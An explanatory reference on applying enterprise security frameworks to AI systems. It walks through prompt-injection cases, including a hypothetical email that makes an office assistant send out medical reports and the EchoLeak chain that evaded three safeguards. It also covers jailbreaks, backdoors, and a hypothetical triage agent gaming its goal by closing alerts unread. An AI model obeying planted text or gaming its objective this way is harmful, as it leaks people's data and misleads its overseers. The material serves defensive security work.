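# Extending enterprise cybersecurity frameworks to AI: vulnerabilities, risk assessment and automated threat detection

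## Cybersecurity frameworks and the AI systems they must now cover

A cybersecurity framework is an organised list of security outcomes or controls that an organisation uses to run and check its security programme. Companies, hospitals and government departments use frameworks so that their security does not depend on the memory of whoever runs it, and so that customers and regulators can check it. Three of the best known are the Cybersecurity Framework (CSF, current edition 2024) and the control catalogue SP 800-53 (2020), both from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and the international standard ISO/IEC 27001 (2022).

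Many organisations that follow these frameworks now run AI systems. Some score claims or payments, some read staff mail, and some act without human approval. These organisations face two separate questions: how to protect AI systems from attack, and how far AI can help protect everything else. The test case for both is a fictional insurer that sells motor and home cover.

### Basic security terms

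An asset is anything the organisation needs to do its work, such as the insurer's claims database. In version 2.0 of the CSF, NIST (2024) gives data, hardware, software, systems, facilities, services and people as examples. A threat is a person or event that could harm an asset, such as a criminal group that steals medical reports and demands money for them. A vulnerability is a weakness that a threat can exploit, such as a known flaw in the database server's software for which nobody has installed the repair. A control is a specific safeguard that someone can put in place and check, for instance a rule that staff install critical repairs within seven days.

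Risk combines the likelihood that a threat will exploit a vulnerability with the harm that would follow. A flaw may therefore need urgent repair on a server that faces the internet and holds every injury claim of the past ten years, while the same flaw can wait on a test machine with made-up data and no outside connection. For this reason, NIST asks organisations in the CSF to record vulnerabilities, threats, likelihoods and impacts separately before ranking their responses. Many keep the results in a risk register, a running list of risks with an owner and a planned response for each. *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026), a NIST draft, explains how to feed these registers into the overall risk profile that senior managers use to divide money among risks as different as a weak server, a bad investment and a lawsuit.

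Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) is a public catalogue that gives each known vulnerability in software products an identifier. CVE-2021-44228, for example, is a flaw in Log4j, a widely used logging component, that let attackers run their own code on a server by getting it to log a specially written line of text. The insurer's staff can use the identifier to ask a supplier whether a product contains that exact flaw and to scan the company's machines for it.

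Security practitioners usually classify harm by whether it damages confidentiality, integrity or availability. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can read information, and the insurer loses it when a claimant's medical report leaks. Integrity means that information stays correct and nobody changes it without authority. A fraudster violates it by swapping the bank account number on an approved claim. Availability means that systems work when people need them, and the insurer would notice its loss most if the claims site failed the morning after a storm. Under the CSF, organisations should protect all three properties for data that is stored, crossing a network or in use by a program.

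### Outcomes, controls and management systems

The CSF is a list of outcomes. NIST groups them under six functions (Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover), which divide into 22 categories and 106 subcategories. Each subcategory is a one-sentence outcome with a code. Under ID.AM-02, for example, the organisation maintains inventories of the software, services and systems it manages.

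Suppose a criminal gets hold of an insurance clerk's password. Govern covers what the company has already decided about who is responsible for security, how much risk the board accepts and what suppliers must do under their contracts. Identify covers knowing which systems the password opens and what they hold. Protect covers safeguards against the criminal, such as a second login step or an account with narrow rights. Under Detect, someone notices a login at three in the morning from a country where the insurer has no staff. Under Respond, the security team locks the account, works out what the intruder touched and informs the people who need to know. Under Recover, it restores any altered records and returns the service to normal. NIST wants organisations to work on all six functions at the same time, and their order is not a ranking. Governance was only a category within Identify in version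 1.1. Version 2.0 makes it a separate function and puts it at the centre because it shapes how the organisation carries out the other five.

NIST deliberately leaves the method open. An organisation describes where it stands in a Current Profile and where it wants to be in a Target Profile, then plans its work to close the gap. Organisations with a common problem can also share a baseline called a Community Profile, and NIST's draft Cyber AI Profile is one of these. The framework covers AI even without that draft, since NIST states that the functions, categories and subcategories apply to AI systems as they do to cloud and mobile ones. It is harder to determine what a one-sentence outcome requires when the system is a language model.

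NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53, 2020) is much more specific. It is a 492-page catalogue of controls in 20 families, from access control to supply chain risk management. NIST develops it for federal information systems, and companies may use it voluntarily. Many controls contain blanks for the organisation to fill in, so two organisations can adopt the same control with different settings. NIST also amends the catalogue between major revisions. In August 2025 it added one new control and two enhancements, which are additions that strengthen an existing control.

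ISO/IEC 27001 sets requirements for a management system, the routines a company uses to assess its risks, choose controls, audit itself and correct what it finds. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) jointly maintain the 19-page standard. An organisation that claims conformity must meet every requirement in clauses 4 to 10, which cover these routines (IEC, 2022). Companies have more choice over controls. Annex A lists 93 possible controls in four groups (organisational, people, physical and technological). According to the American National Standards Institute's *ISO/IEC 27001:2013 & ISO/IEC 27001:2022 Comparison*, a company must produce a Statement of Applicability, which names the controls it needs, records whether it has implemented them and justifies every Annex A control it excludes.

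An outside body can then certify the company, which is the main practical difference from the two NIST documents. Certification is voluntary, but customers and regulators often look for it. A certificate confirms that the routines exist and operate. It does not certify test results for any particular system, and two insurers with the same certificate may have chosen different controls.

### One safeguard in three documents

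Least privilege is the rule that a user or program gets only the access its task requires. The CSF includes it in subcategory PR.AA-05, under which the organisation defines access permissions in a policy, enforces and reviews them, and applies least privilege and separation of duties (splitting a sensitive task so that no one person can complete it alone). The subcategory does not specify how to do this, so the insurer can choose its own methods.

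SP 800-53 covers least privilege in control AC-6. As reproduced online in STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*, the control limits access to what is "necessary to accomplish assigned organizational tasks", both for users and for "processes acting on behalf of users". One enhancement, AC-6(8), also requires organisations to prevent software from running with higher privileges than the person who runs it, but leaves a blank for which software this covers. FedRAMP's *Access Control*, from the US government programme that authorises cloud services, fills the blank with any software except what the provider has explicitly documented, a requirement an assessor can check on a given machine.

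The nearest match in ISO/IEC 27001 is Annex A control 5.15, which covers access control as a whole. It requires rules for physical and logical access based on business and security requirements. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 27002, gives detailed guidance. According to ISMS.online, a firm that sells compliance software, the rules cover both people and non-human entities such as devices and services. An auditor would expect to see the policy, someone responsible for it and evidence of regular reviews.

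NIST publishes tables that link its controls to the CSF and to ISO/IEC 27001, but warns readers not to assume that linked entries are equivalent. A company that judges that it has met the CSF's PR.AA-05 may still fail NIST control AC-6(8).

The access control rules in all three documents already cover software that acts on a person's behalf, so they apply to AI assistants without any change of wording. Deciding what access is "necessary" is difficult, however, for a program whose next action depends on the text it has just read. An assistant that runs with exactly its user's permissions satisfies AC-6(8), but a stranger may still be able to steer it by email, an attack known as prompt injection.

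### The parts of an AI system

Since the White House's executive order of 29 September 2026, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), US federal agencies have used "Super Intelligence" (SI) instead of "AI" in new documents. This reference uses "AI". *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that the order takes its definition of SI from the existing legal definition of AI. In a federal security document, "SI" can therefore refer to a system as ordinary as a fraud filter and does not mean a machine more intelligent than people.

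The core of an AI system is a model, a mathematical function that turns an input into an output. Its behaviour depends on its weights, which are numbers, often billions of them, stored in a file. During training, software runs the model on examples, called the training data, and adjusts the weights a little at a time to bring the outputs closer to the desired ones. The weights file is an asset because anyone who copies it and knows the model's design can run the model elsewhere. The training data is also an asset because anyone who can alter it can influence what the model learns.

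A language model takes in text, called the prompt, and produces text one fragment at a time. Besides what the user typed, the prompt usually contains standing instructions from the developer, earlier turns of the conversation and, in many office systems, documents that the surrounding software has retrieved because they seem relevant. The system may also have tools, which are functions such as searching a folder, sending a message or running code. Permissions determine what those tools can access or change.

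When an employee of the insurer asks the office assistant to tell a customer the status of her claim, the software searches the employee's mailbox and the shared folders and adds the best matches to the prompt. The model then produces a request, in a fixed format, to use the mail tool, specifying the address and text. The software checks the request against the employee's permissions, sends the message and adds the result to the prompt, and the model writes a short confirmation. The model only produces text, and ordinary software acts on it, so "AI system" here means the model together with the data, software, permissions and infrastructure that make it usable. A security team that examines only the model will miss most of the places where it could put a control.

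A predictive model outputs only a score, a category or a forecast. A language-model assistant answers requests in words, and a person decides what to do with the answer. An agent can act through tools, often taking several steps in a row and choosing each one based on the last result. Security specialists have reason to treat these systems separately, and NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2026), a project to adapt the control catalogue to AI, includes plans for separate guidance on generative assistants, predictive systems, single agents and groups of agents. In practice, the line between assistant and agent is blurry because many products that began as assistants have since gained tools. Once a product can send mail, it is an agent, even if it is still called an assistant.

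### The example insurer

The insurer organises its security programme around the CSF and holds an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate. Its security operations centre (SOC) watches for attacks and responds to them. The insurer runs three AI systems.

| System | What it can read | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Office assistant | The employee's mailbox, including mail from strangers, and the shared documents open to that employee | Summarise, draft, and send mail from the employee's account |
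| Fraud-scoring model | The fields of a new claim and the customer's claims history | Put out a score between 0 and 1 |
| Alert-triage agent | Security alerts, system logs and reports on known attackers | Close an alert, pass it to an analyst, or cut a staff laptop off the network |

The office assistant uses a language model that the insurer rents from a supplier. The insurer never sees the weights or training data and controls only the standing instructions, search, tools and permissions around the model. The system is an agent by the definition above, though the staff call it an assistant.

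The insurer trained the fraud-scoring model itself, on past claims that its investigators had marked as honest or fraudulent, and it keeps both the data and the weights on its own servers. The model has no tools, but the claims software automatically pays low-scoring claims and sends high-scoring ones to an investigator. A fraudster who can make a false claim score low can therefore get paid without breaking into any system.

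The SOC receives far more alerts than its analysts can read, so the triage agent, also built on a rented language model, first sorts them into those to dismiss, those to investigate and those that need immediate action. The agent may isolate a laptop without approval, but an analyst must approve isolating a server because a mistake there could stop the payment of claims.

For the office assistant and the fraud-scoring model, the security question is how to protect them. For the triage agent, the security team must also ask whether it catches attacks that the analysts would have missed, and how often it raises false alarms or wrongly isolates laptops. NIST's draft *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) treats these two questions separately, under the headings "Secure" and "Defend", and adds a third heading, "Thwart",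 for attackers who use AI. Good results on one question do not guarantee good results on the other. An agent could sort ordinary alerts better than any analyst and still close the alert for a real attack because the intruder had written a misleading line into the log it was reading.

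## What makes a vulnerability specific to AI

People use "AI vulnerability" for problems with different causes. If the insurer's staff put the fraud-scoring model on an inference server, a machine that runs a model and returns its outputs, and forget to require a login, anyone on the internet can submit invented claims and read the scores. This is an ordinary software flaw, and the same mistake would expose a customer database.

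Suppose instead that a stranger sends an employee an email that includes a sentence telling the office AI assistant to forward the last ten messages to an outside address. If the assistant forwards them, the login, the permissions and the mail tool have all worked as intended, and the weakness is in how the model has learned to respond to text.

A policyholder might also use a public image generator to add a dent to a photograph of an undamaged car. This misuse exposes the insurer to fraud, but the image generator is working as designed.

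Of these cases, only the forwarded emails involve an AI-specific vulnerability, which is a weakness that comes from what a model has learned and that an attacker can exploit to damage confidentiality, integrity or availability. NIST drew a similar line in January 2026, when it asked for public comment on the security of AI agents (Federal Register, 2026). It set aside risks that agents share with other software, such as flaws in login mechanisms or memory management, and asked about those that come from the models inside them.

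Some of those risks need no attacker. According to the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026), a digest of more than 80 replies, NIST's request also covered uncompromised models that do harm through specification gaming, which means satisfying a goal as written but not as intended. The triage agent would do this if its developers had rewarded it for keeping the queue short and it closed alerts without reading them. The insurer must plan for such malfunctions, but they become vulnerabilities only if someone can exploit them. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) also distinguishes attacks on AI systems from harm through misuse, malfunction or unintended actions.

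### Four tests

In *No CVE, no problem*, the security product manager Yonatan Keller points out that the usual ways of classifying flaws assume that a defect has an identifiable cause, that other people can reproduce it, that it affects known versions, and that a supplier is responsible for repairing it. These assumptions can serve as tests of whether someone can locate a flaw in code or configuration, reproduce it every time, tie it to a version, and close it with a patch.

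The exposed inference server passes all four tests, but the office assistant that forwards private messages does badly on each. Nobody can identify which of its model's billions of weights are faulty. The software usually chooses each fragment of text partly at random, so the same email may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. The supplier may also replace the rented model without any change by the insurer, so the affected version is hard to identify.

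The randomness means that a tester can miss an attack that works. If an attack works on 5% of independent attempts, a tester who tries it ten times has a 60% chance of never seeing it succeed (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). The tester would need 59 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it succeed at least once. A useful test result therefore gives an attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal in a stated test.

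A patch is also harder to trust. The supplier can train the model to resist one planted sentence, but a differently worded one may still work. In the NIST report *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) contrast this with modern cryptography, where researchers can prove some methods secure under stated conditions. No comparable proofs exist for the machine-learning algorithms in wide use, and developers adopt many defences because they appear to work in practice. In June 2026, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof, based on the logic of Gödel's incompleteness theorems, that supports continuously monitoring and updating AI systems.

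Of the four tests, location and repair are more reliable than the other two, because they show whether a programmer can correct a definite mistake or whether someone must change a model's behaviour and measure the remaining risk. The fraud-scoring model gives the same claim the same score every time, and its weights file has a version, but a fraudster can still exploit what it has learned. Some ordinary bugs also appear only when two events happen in a particular order.

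### A jailbreak, an invented package and an agent with too much access

In a jailbreak, a user words a request so that a model does something its developer meant it to refuse. Nobody can trace the cause to a line of code, success varies between attempts, and the same wording may work on several companies' models. The developer can block known wordings but can't be sure of blocking the next one. A jailbreak therefore exploits a learned weakness, even though its purpose is usually misuse. The harm to the insurer ranges from embarrassment, if an employee gets the office assistant to write a rude poem, to a breach of confidentiality, if the employee gets it to reveal a colleague's medical claim.

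A code assistant sometimes recommends a package (a ready-made component that programmers download) that does not exist. Without an attacker, this is an inaccuracy of the kind that Vassilev and colleagues leave out of their report. But an attacker who notices that a model often invents the same name can publish malicious code under it and wait for programmers to install it. The invented name is a learned error that fails the location test. The installation is an ordinary security problem, and the programmer's company can stop the attack with an ordinary control, allowing only packages from an approved list, even if the model keeps inventing names.

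Excessive permissions are simpler to classify. Suppose the insurer's staff gave the triage agent an account that can isolate servers, and relied on a sentence in its instructions to make it wait for an analyst's approval. An administrator can find the excess permission, see it on every inspection, tie it to a particular configuration and remove it. It is therefore an ordinary flaw, although it is much more dangerous when an attacker can mislead the model. Removing the permission is also quicker than waiting for a model that nobody can mislead.

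### NIST's taxonomy of attacks

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of models. NIST first published guidelines on it in January 2024, and the current final edition dates from March 2025. In it, Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks on the surrounding platform, such as those on an exposed inference server, to older taxonomies. They treat predictive and generative systems separately and classify each attack by the life cycle stage and the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge.

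An attacker may aim to make a system unavailable, corrupt its outputs (an integrity violation) or extract information (a privacy compromise). "Privacy" here includes secrets about the model itself, such as its weights, which most security teams would classify under confidentiality. Generative systems have a further category, misuse, for attacks that bypass a developer's restrictions on harmful uses.

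Attacks on AI systems happen during either training or deployment. Poisoning happens during training, when an attacker plants or alters examples or tampers with the model. Evasion happens during deployment, when an attacker changes an input to get the output they want. Most attempts to extract private information also happen during deployment.

Vassilev and colleagues list six attacker capabilities for predictive systems. An attacker may control the training data, the model's parameters, the inputs at deployment or the source code, or may only be able to send queries and see the results. The sixth, "label limit", is a restriction on attackers who can plant training examples but cannot choose their labels. For example, a fraudster may file small false claims in the hope that they will become training data, but the insurer's investigators decide which claims to mark as honest.

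Attackers range from white-box, who know everything about the system, to black-box, who know almost nothing and can at most query it. A fraudster who sees only whether a claim was paid is close to black-box. A former employee who knows which claim fields the model uses, but has no copy of the weights, is a gray-box attacker. White-box attackers may be rare, but testers simulate them to find out how a system performs in the worst case.

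Together, these categories let the insurer break down a vague worry that someone could fool the fraud model into entries it can compare. In one entry, a fraudster with black-box knowledge rewrites a claim until it scores low. This attack violates integrity at deployment and requires control of only the claim. Backdoor poisoning usually requires much more, because the attacker must plant a pattern in the training data and later put the same pattern in a claim. The insurer therefore has two chances to stop it.

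The 2025 edition of NIST's adversarial machine learning taxonomy was the first to include an index of attacks and defences, according to NIST. Each attack has an identifier, such as NISTAML.015 for indirect prompt injection, in which hostile text arrives in a document or email that the model reads. This attack appears under availability, integrity and privacy because an attacker can use it to compromise any of the three.

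The 2025 edition's section on the security of agents is less than a page long. Agents are the focus of the next edition, SP 2400-102, which NIST released as a public draft on 9 November 2026. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin et al., 2026) keeps the classification by goal, knowledge, capability and stage, and adds a second index for attacks on agents, which NIST says will allow "fine-grain referencing". If a misleading log line made the insurer's triage agent isolate laptops, the insurer would have to record the attack under a general entry for generative AI in the 2025 index. A separate index lets a company, or another standard, refer to attacks on agents as a group. The comment period runs until 18 December 2026, so the entries may still change.

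### How CVE, CWE and ATLAS record AI flaws

CVE identifies individual flaws in products. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), run by the US non-profit MITRE, classifies the kinds of mistake behind them. A third catalogue, MITRE ATLAS, describes what attackers do.

MITRE classifies prompt injection as CWE-1427, *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*. The class covers products that build prompts from outside data in a way that leaves the language model unable to tell a user's input from the developer's instructions. MITRE added the class on 19 November 2024 and revised it on 30 April 2026, according to CVE Find's *CWE-1427 Detail* (2024). MITRE's companion catalogue of defences, D3FEND, lists no countermeasure on its page for the class, *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*. That page is experimental, so the gap shows that the catalogue is incomplete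 and does not mean that no defence exists.

The vulnerability database GCVE lists 19 vulnerabilities under CWE-1427, *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*. The newest, from August 2026, affects Amazon's Strands Agents Tools before version 0.8.0, where a prompt injection could bypass the consent step for a tool that runs commands. An earlier vulnerability could let an attacker extract the contents of a private discussion on GitLab, a platform for storing and discussing code. In another entry, the code editor Eclipse Theia before version 1.71.0 automatically loaded files that could override its AI agent's instructions.

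These cases fit CVE well because each involves an identifiable product and affected versions. A new release could fix the specific flaw but leave the underlying language model as easy to mislead as before. In October 2025, the CVE programme's AI working group presented a draft playbook on when AI flaws should receive identifiers. The draft covered prompt injection and model deserialization bugs, in which loading a saved model file can run code hidden inside it. Minutes of the CVE Board (2025) record the group's view that most problems arise in applications of models.

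The CVE Program's rules for assigning vulnerability identifiers do not exclude AI. Notes from a CVE Program (2024) workshop list technology-neutral assignment as one of the biggest changes in *CNA Rules v4.0* (CVE Program, 2024), which took effect on 8 August 2024. The current edition, *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (CVE Program, 2026), has been in force since 25 August 2026. It says that the organisations that assign identifiers, often the suppliers themselves, must not base their decision solely on the type of technology. They need reasonable evidence of a vulnerability, but they should assign an identifier whether or not a fix exists, so a flaw that cannot be patched can still enter the catalogue.

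Several AI flaws fit less well:

- **Jailbreaks.** Assigners should not normally count the bypassing of "inherently imperfect detection" as a vulnerability. A guardrail (a rule, filter or classifier that decides what an AI system may take in, put out or do) often relies on such detection, so many jailbreaks probably fall outside CVE.
- **Private systems.** Products that were never publicly available should not receive identifiers. The insurer must record weaknesses in its own fraud-scoring model in its risk register.
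- **Excessive permissions.** An insecure default setting in a product should count as a vulnerability. A well-documented change that an authorised administrator makes should not, so the triage agent's extra access would not qualify if the insurer's own staff had granted it.

A weakness that many models share is harder still, because no single vendor can fix it. Every CVE record must name at least one affected product. Products that share vulnerable code share one identifier, but models from different companies can have the same learned weakness without sharing any code. When products are vulnerable because they use another product's functions or specification, each vulnerable implementation should get its own identifier if there is a secure way to use those functions or that specification, or if the assigner is unsure. If there is no secure way, they all share one identifier.

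Conventional software has run into the same difficulty. *The CVE program's new rules*, from the security firm Semgrep, compares two flaws involving HTTP/2, a protocol for web traffic. Rapid Reset received a single identifier although it affected many products, while CONTINUATION Flood led to dozens of identifiers. Nobody has settled whether a language model can read untrusted text securely, so separate identifiers seem the likelier result for prompt injection. A search for the insurer's office assistant could then find nothing because nobody had reported the flaw in that product, and the repair to GitLab would not protect it.

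Under the rules, assigners who cannot reach a clear decision should err on the side of giving an identifier, and the programme must consider new guidance if a consensus forms around a "vulnerability-like" issue. Much of the programme's recent AI work has instead concerned the large number of flaws that AI finds in other software. A CVE Program (2026) forum on that subject in July ended without clear consensus on the scope of broader changes.

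ATLAS describes attackers' methods, such as poisoning and evasion, so it avoids the problem of naming a product. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) compares it to MITRE ATT&CK, the catalogue of attacker behaviour that many security teams already use for conventional systems. The insurer can use ATLAS to decide what to test and watch for, but not to determine whether a particular product is vulnerable.

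Other public databases do not fill that gap. Krawczyk and colleagues counted only 40 vulnerability entries in the AI Vulnerability Database, all from 2022 and 2023. The AI Incident Database had 1,366 distinct incidents by March 2026, but it records harm and near-harm, and contributors often leave out details such as the cause of the failure.

### Attack classes and the insurer's systems

The insurer's risks depend heavily on who writes the text or data that each model reads. The fraud-scoring model takes no instructions, so prompt injection does not affect it, but it learns from claims that fraudsters may have written. The two language-model systems read text from outsiders and can act on it.

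| Attack class | Office assistant | Fraud-scoring model | Alert-triage agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect prompt injection | A stranger's email makes it send out private messages | Does not apply | A line in a log makes it close the alert for a real intrusion |
| Evasion | A scam email is worded so that the summary calls it routine | A fraudster changes claim details until the score falls | An intruder imitates normal activity so that it dismisses the alert |
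| Poisoning | A false document in a shared folder distorts later answers | False claims marked as honest teach it to trust a pattern | A false report on an attacker leads it to ignore real traces |
| Supply-chain attack | The supplier's model contains a hidden backdoor | A tampered software library alters the model during training | The supplier's model contains a hidden backdoor |
| Privacy attack | It reveals its standing instructions or a customer's data | Repeated queries reveal training data or help someone copy the model | It reveals details from security logs |
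| Availability attack | Inputs that need heavy computation slow it down | Poisoned data makes its scores useless | Inputs that need heavy computation delay triage during an attack |
| Misuse | An employee gets round a guardrail to draft a fraudulent letter | Little scope, since it only returns a score | A dishonest analyst persuades it to cut off a colleague's laptop |

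## Prompt injection: how hostile text redirects an AI assistant

A conventional program keeps its instructions separate from the data it processes. When the insurer's payroll software reads a spreadsheet, nothing in the surname column can change how it calculates tax. A language model has no such separation. The office assistant's prompt is one long text that includes both the developer's standing instructions and a stranger's email, and the model uses all of it to predict the next fragment. In a prompt injection, the model treats text as an instruction when it should treat it as data.

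Developers can put labels around an email and tell the model that nothing between them is an instruction, and suppliers train models to give the developer's instructions priority. But the labels are more text in the same stream as the email, and the priority is a tendency learned from examples. These measures make an attack less likely to work, but they do not enforce a boundary the way file permissions stop a clerk from opening the payroll folder.

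The developer also cannot simply tell the model to ignore every request in an email, because much office work consists of acting on such requests. If a customer emails to ask for a copy of her policy and an employee tells the assistant to deal with it, the assistant has to do what the customer asks. The model must somehow separate the requests the employee would want it to fulfil from the rest, and an attacker can word a request to look like one the employee would want fulfilled.

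### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaks

In a direct injection, the attacker is the user. For example, an employee might tell the office assistant to ignore its developer's rules and print its standing instructions. In an indirect injection, the attacker plants text in content that the assistant will read, and the user is usually the victim.

Either kind of injection can serve as a jailbreak if it aims to get past the model's refusals. An employee who talks the assistant into drafting a fraudulent letter is jailbreaking it through direct injection, and a planted email could do the same indirectly. Most indirect injections do not need a jailbreak. Sending messages is a routine task for the office assistant, so a model that reliably refuses to help with fraud may still send a medical report to the wrong person.

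Indirect attacks are also harder to stop. OpenAI tested its GPT-5.6 Sol model with an automated attacker in August 2026. About 0.05% of direct attacks succeeded, compared with 3.77% of indirect ones, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*.

### A hostile email reaches the office assistant

Suppose a stranger emails one of the insurer's claims handlers about a car damaged by hail. One paragraph of the email, written like an office notice, asks for recent medical reports to be sent to an outside address. The mail filter finds no malware and delivers the message, but the handler never opens it.

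Two days later, the handler asks the assistant what is outstanding on the hail claims. The search software picks out the stranger's email because it contains the right words, and adds it to the prompt with several claim files. The model produces a summary of the claims and a request to mail the medical reports to the stranger. The software checks the request against the handler's permissions and sends the reports, because the handler may read them and may write to people outside the company. The handler sees a sensible summary, and the mail log shows a message from the handler's account.

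The attacker did not need to know who the handler was or when they would use the assistant. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Fable 5.1 notes that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes and reach every agent that summarises it.

This kind of theft is possible only when a system has access to private data, reads content from people the company does not trust, and can send data out. The software developer Willison (2025) calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". If the insurer removes any one of the three conditions, an attacker cannot steal the medical reports this way. The office assistant meets all three because it is built to read a mailbox and answer people.

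The three conditions apply to data theft, but an injection can do other damage even when the assistant has no way to send data out. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a marketing email contains an instruction to mark a message about an urgent contract deadline as read and leave it out of the assistant's summary. If the assistant complies, the user misses the deadline even though no data leaves the company.

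### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant much like the insurer's, had a vulnerability of this kind, which security researchers at Aim Labs named EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711). *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack from Aim Labs' account. The attacker only had to send an employee an email. Copilot could read the employee's mail and any file the employee could open, so all of that material was within the attacker's reach. When the employee later asked Copilot about something sensitive, the software retrieved the hostile email along with the internal documents. The model then put confidential details in the web address of an image in its answer.

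The program that displayed Copilot's answer fetched the image automatically, and that request carried the details to the attacker's server. Copilot could not send email on its own, and the employee only had to use it normally, without clicking on anything. The insurer therefore could not rule out this sort of leak just by removing the assistant's mail tool, because anything that connects to an outside server, including the display of an image, can leak data.

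Microsoft had three safeguards in place: a classifier that looked for injected instructions, a filter that removed outside links from answers, and a list of approved sites from which images could load. The hostile email read like an ordinary business request and got past the classifier. The link was in a format the filter did not recognise, and the image request went through a Microsoft service on the approved list.

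Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft repaired it on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install. Microsoft published the CVE record on 11 June and said that nobody had exploited the flaw in the wild, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of a prompt injection that took data from an AI system in production, although its only known use was by researchers. Willison describes the method as an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products.

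An attacker can gain more than data from an agent that can run commands. *The Prompt Injection Quest to RCE with Fable-5 in Claude Code* (veganmosfet, July 2026) demonstrated that a request to summarise a simple code repository could end with the agent running untrusted code without asking permission. The consent flaw in Amazon's Strands Agents Tools could have had a similar result. Neither the demonstration nor the reported vulnerability involved a known victim.

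### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), the Spanish national cybersecurity institute's entry for EchoLeak, rates the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10. It classifies the flaw under CWE-77, the general class for command injection, even though MITRE already had a separate class for prompt injection. The older label suggests that security teams already know this problem and how to fix it.

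The best-known injection attack is SQL injection. SQL is a language for database commands. Suppose the insurer's website builds a command by pasting in whatever a customer types in the policy-number box. Someone who types SQL there may be able to make the database return every policy. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, in which the program sends the database a command with a placeholder and supplies the customer's text separately. The database then uses that text only as a value to look up, even if it contains SQL.

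In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C accepts that the two attacks look alike, since in each an outsider supplies data and the system acts on it as an instruction. SQL injection was first described in the 1990s but peaked around 2010, when SQL had become a core part of many websites and few of them had dealt with the risk. It took a decade of breaches to produce safer defaults. Companies are now at a similar stage in adding language models to their applications, so the pattern may repeat.

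The database fix does not carry over to language models because it relies on separating commands from values. A database engine executes commands and stores or compares values, so a programmer can force it to treat a piece of text as a value. A language model uses all the text it receives to predict what comes next, so the insurer cannot give it an email in a way that guarantees the email will never influence its next action. If the email had no influence at all, the model could not summarise it.

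David C concludes that there is a good chance nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as SQL injection. The forecast concerns models built like today's, and the post does not prove that a different design could not separate the two roles. Either way, a company deciding what to install this year should reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks, and should not use a language model for a task if the remaining risk is too high.

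### Excessive permissions multiply the harm

The post suggests another comparison, the "confused deputy", a program with high privileges that someone with lower privileges tricks into acting for them. In the hail example, the stranger had no right to read medical reports, but the assistant did. David C advises companies to assume that an injection could do whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the system's tools.

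Prompt injection makes surplus permissions more dangerous. Suppose a claims handler has worked in three departments and kept access to the injury files of the first two. While only the handler can use that access, the risk is small, because the handler is honest and has no reason to look. Once an AI assistant works with the handler's permissions, anyone who can write to the handler might reach those files through it.

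Removing the old access would keep the injury files safe even if every injection succeeded, though it would not make injections less likely to succeed. David C repeats a stricter rule from an online discussion, under which a model's privileges drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. If this rule were applied literally, the office assistant could not open a claim file or send mail while a stranger's email was in its prompt. That would have stopped the theft in the hail example, but it would also block much of what the staff use the assistant for.

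### How often attacks succeed

Published attack success rates for 2026 range from below 0.1% to above 90%. Much of the spread comes from how many attempts the attacker gets and whether they can learn from failures.

Dziemian and colleagues report on a competition in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 late-2025 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and six other developers. Participants knew which action they had to trigger and could revise an attack and try again after seeing the agent's response, but they could not continue the conversation. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the action and did not reveal the attack in its final answer to the user. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

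Those percentages include failed experiments by beginners. At least one attack succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios, and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Dziemian and colleagues regard their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because real attackers seldom see so much of the conversation. That seems too optimistic, because a skilled attacker would do better than the average participant, and the count of successes excludes attacks that caused the harmful action but left a trace in the answer.

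The competition also showed that attacks on one supplier's model can work on another's. When the researchers replayed the 44 collected attacks that had worked against Opus 4.5, between 44% and 81% worked on each of the other models. An attacker who does not know which model the insurer rents can therefore develop attacks on the most resistant one.

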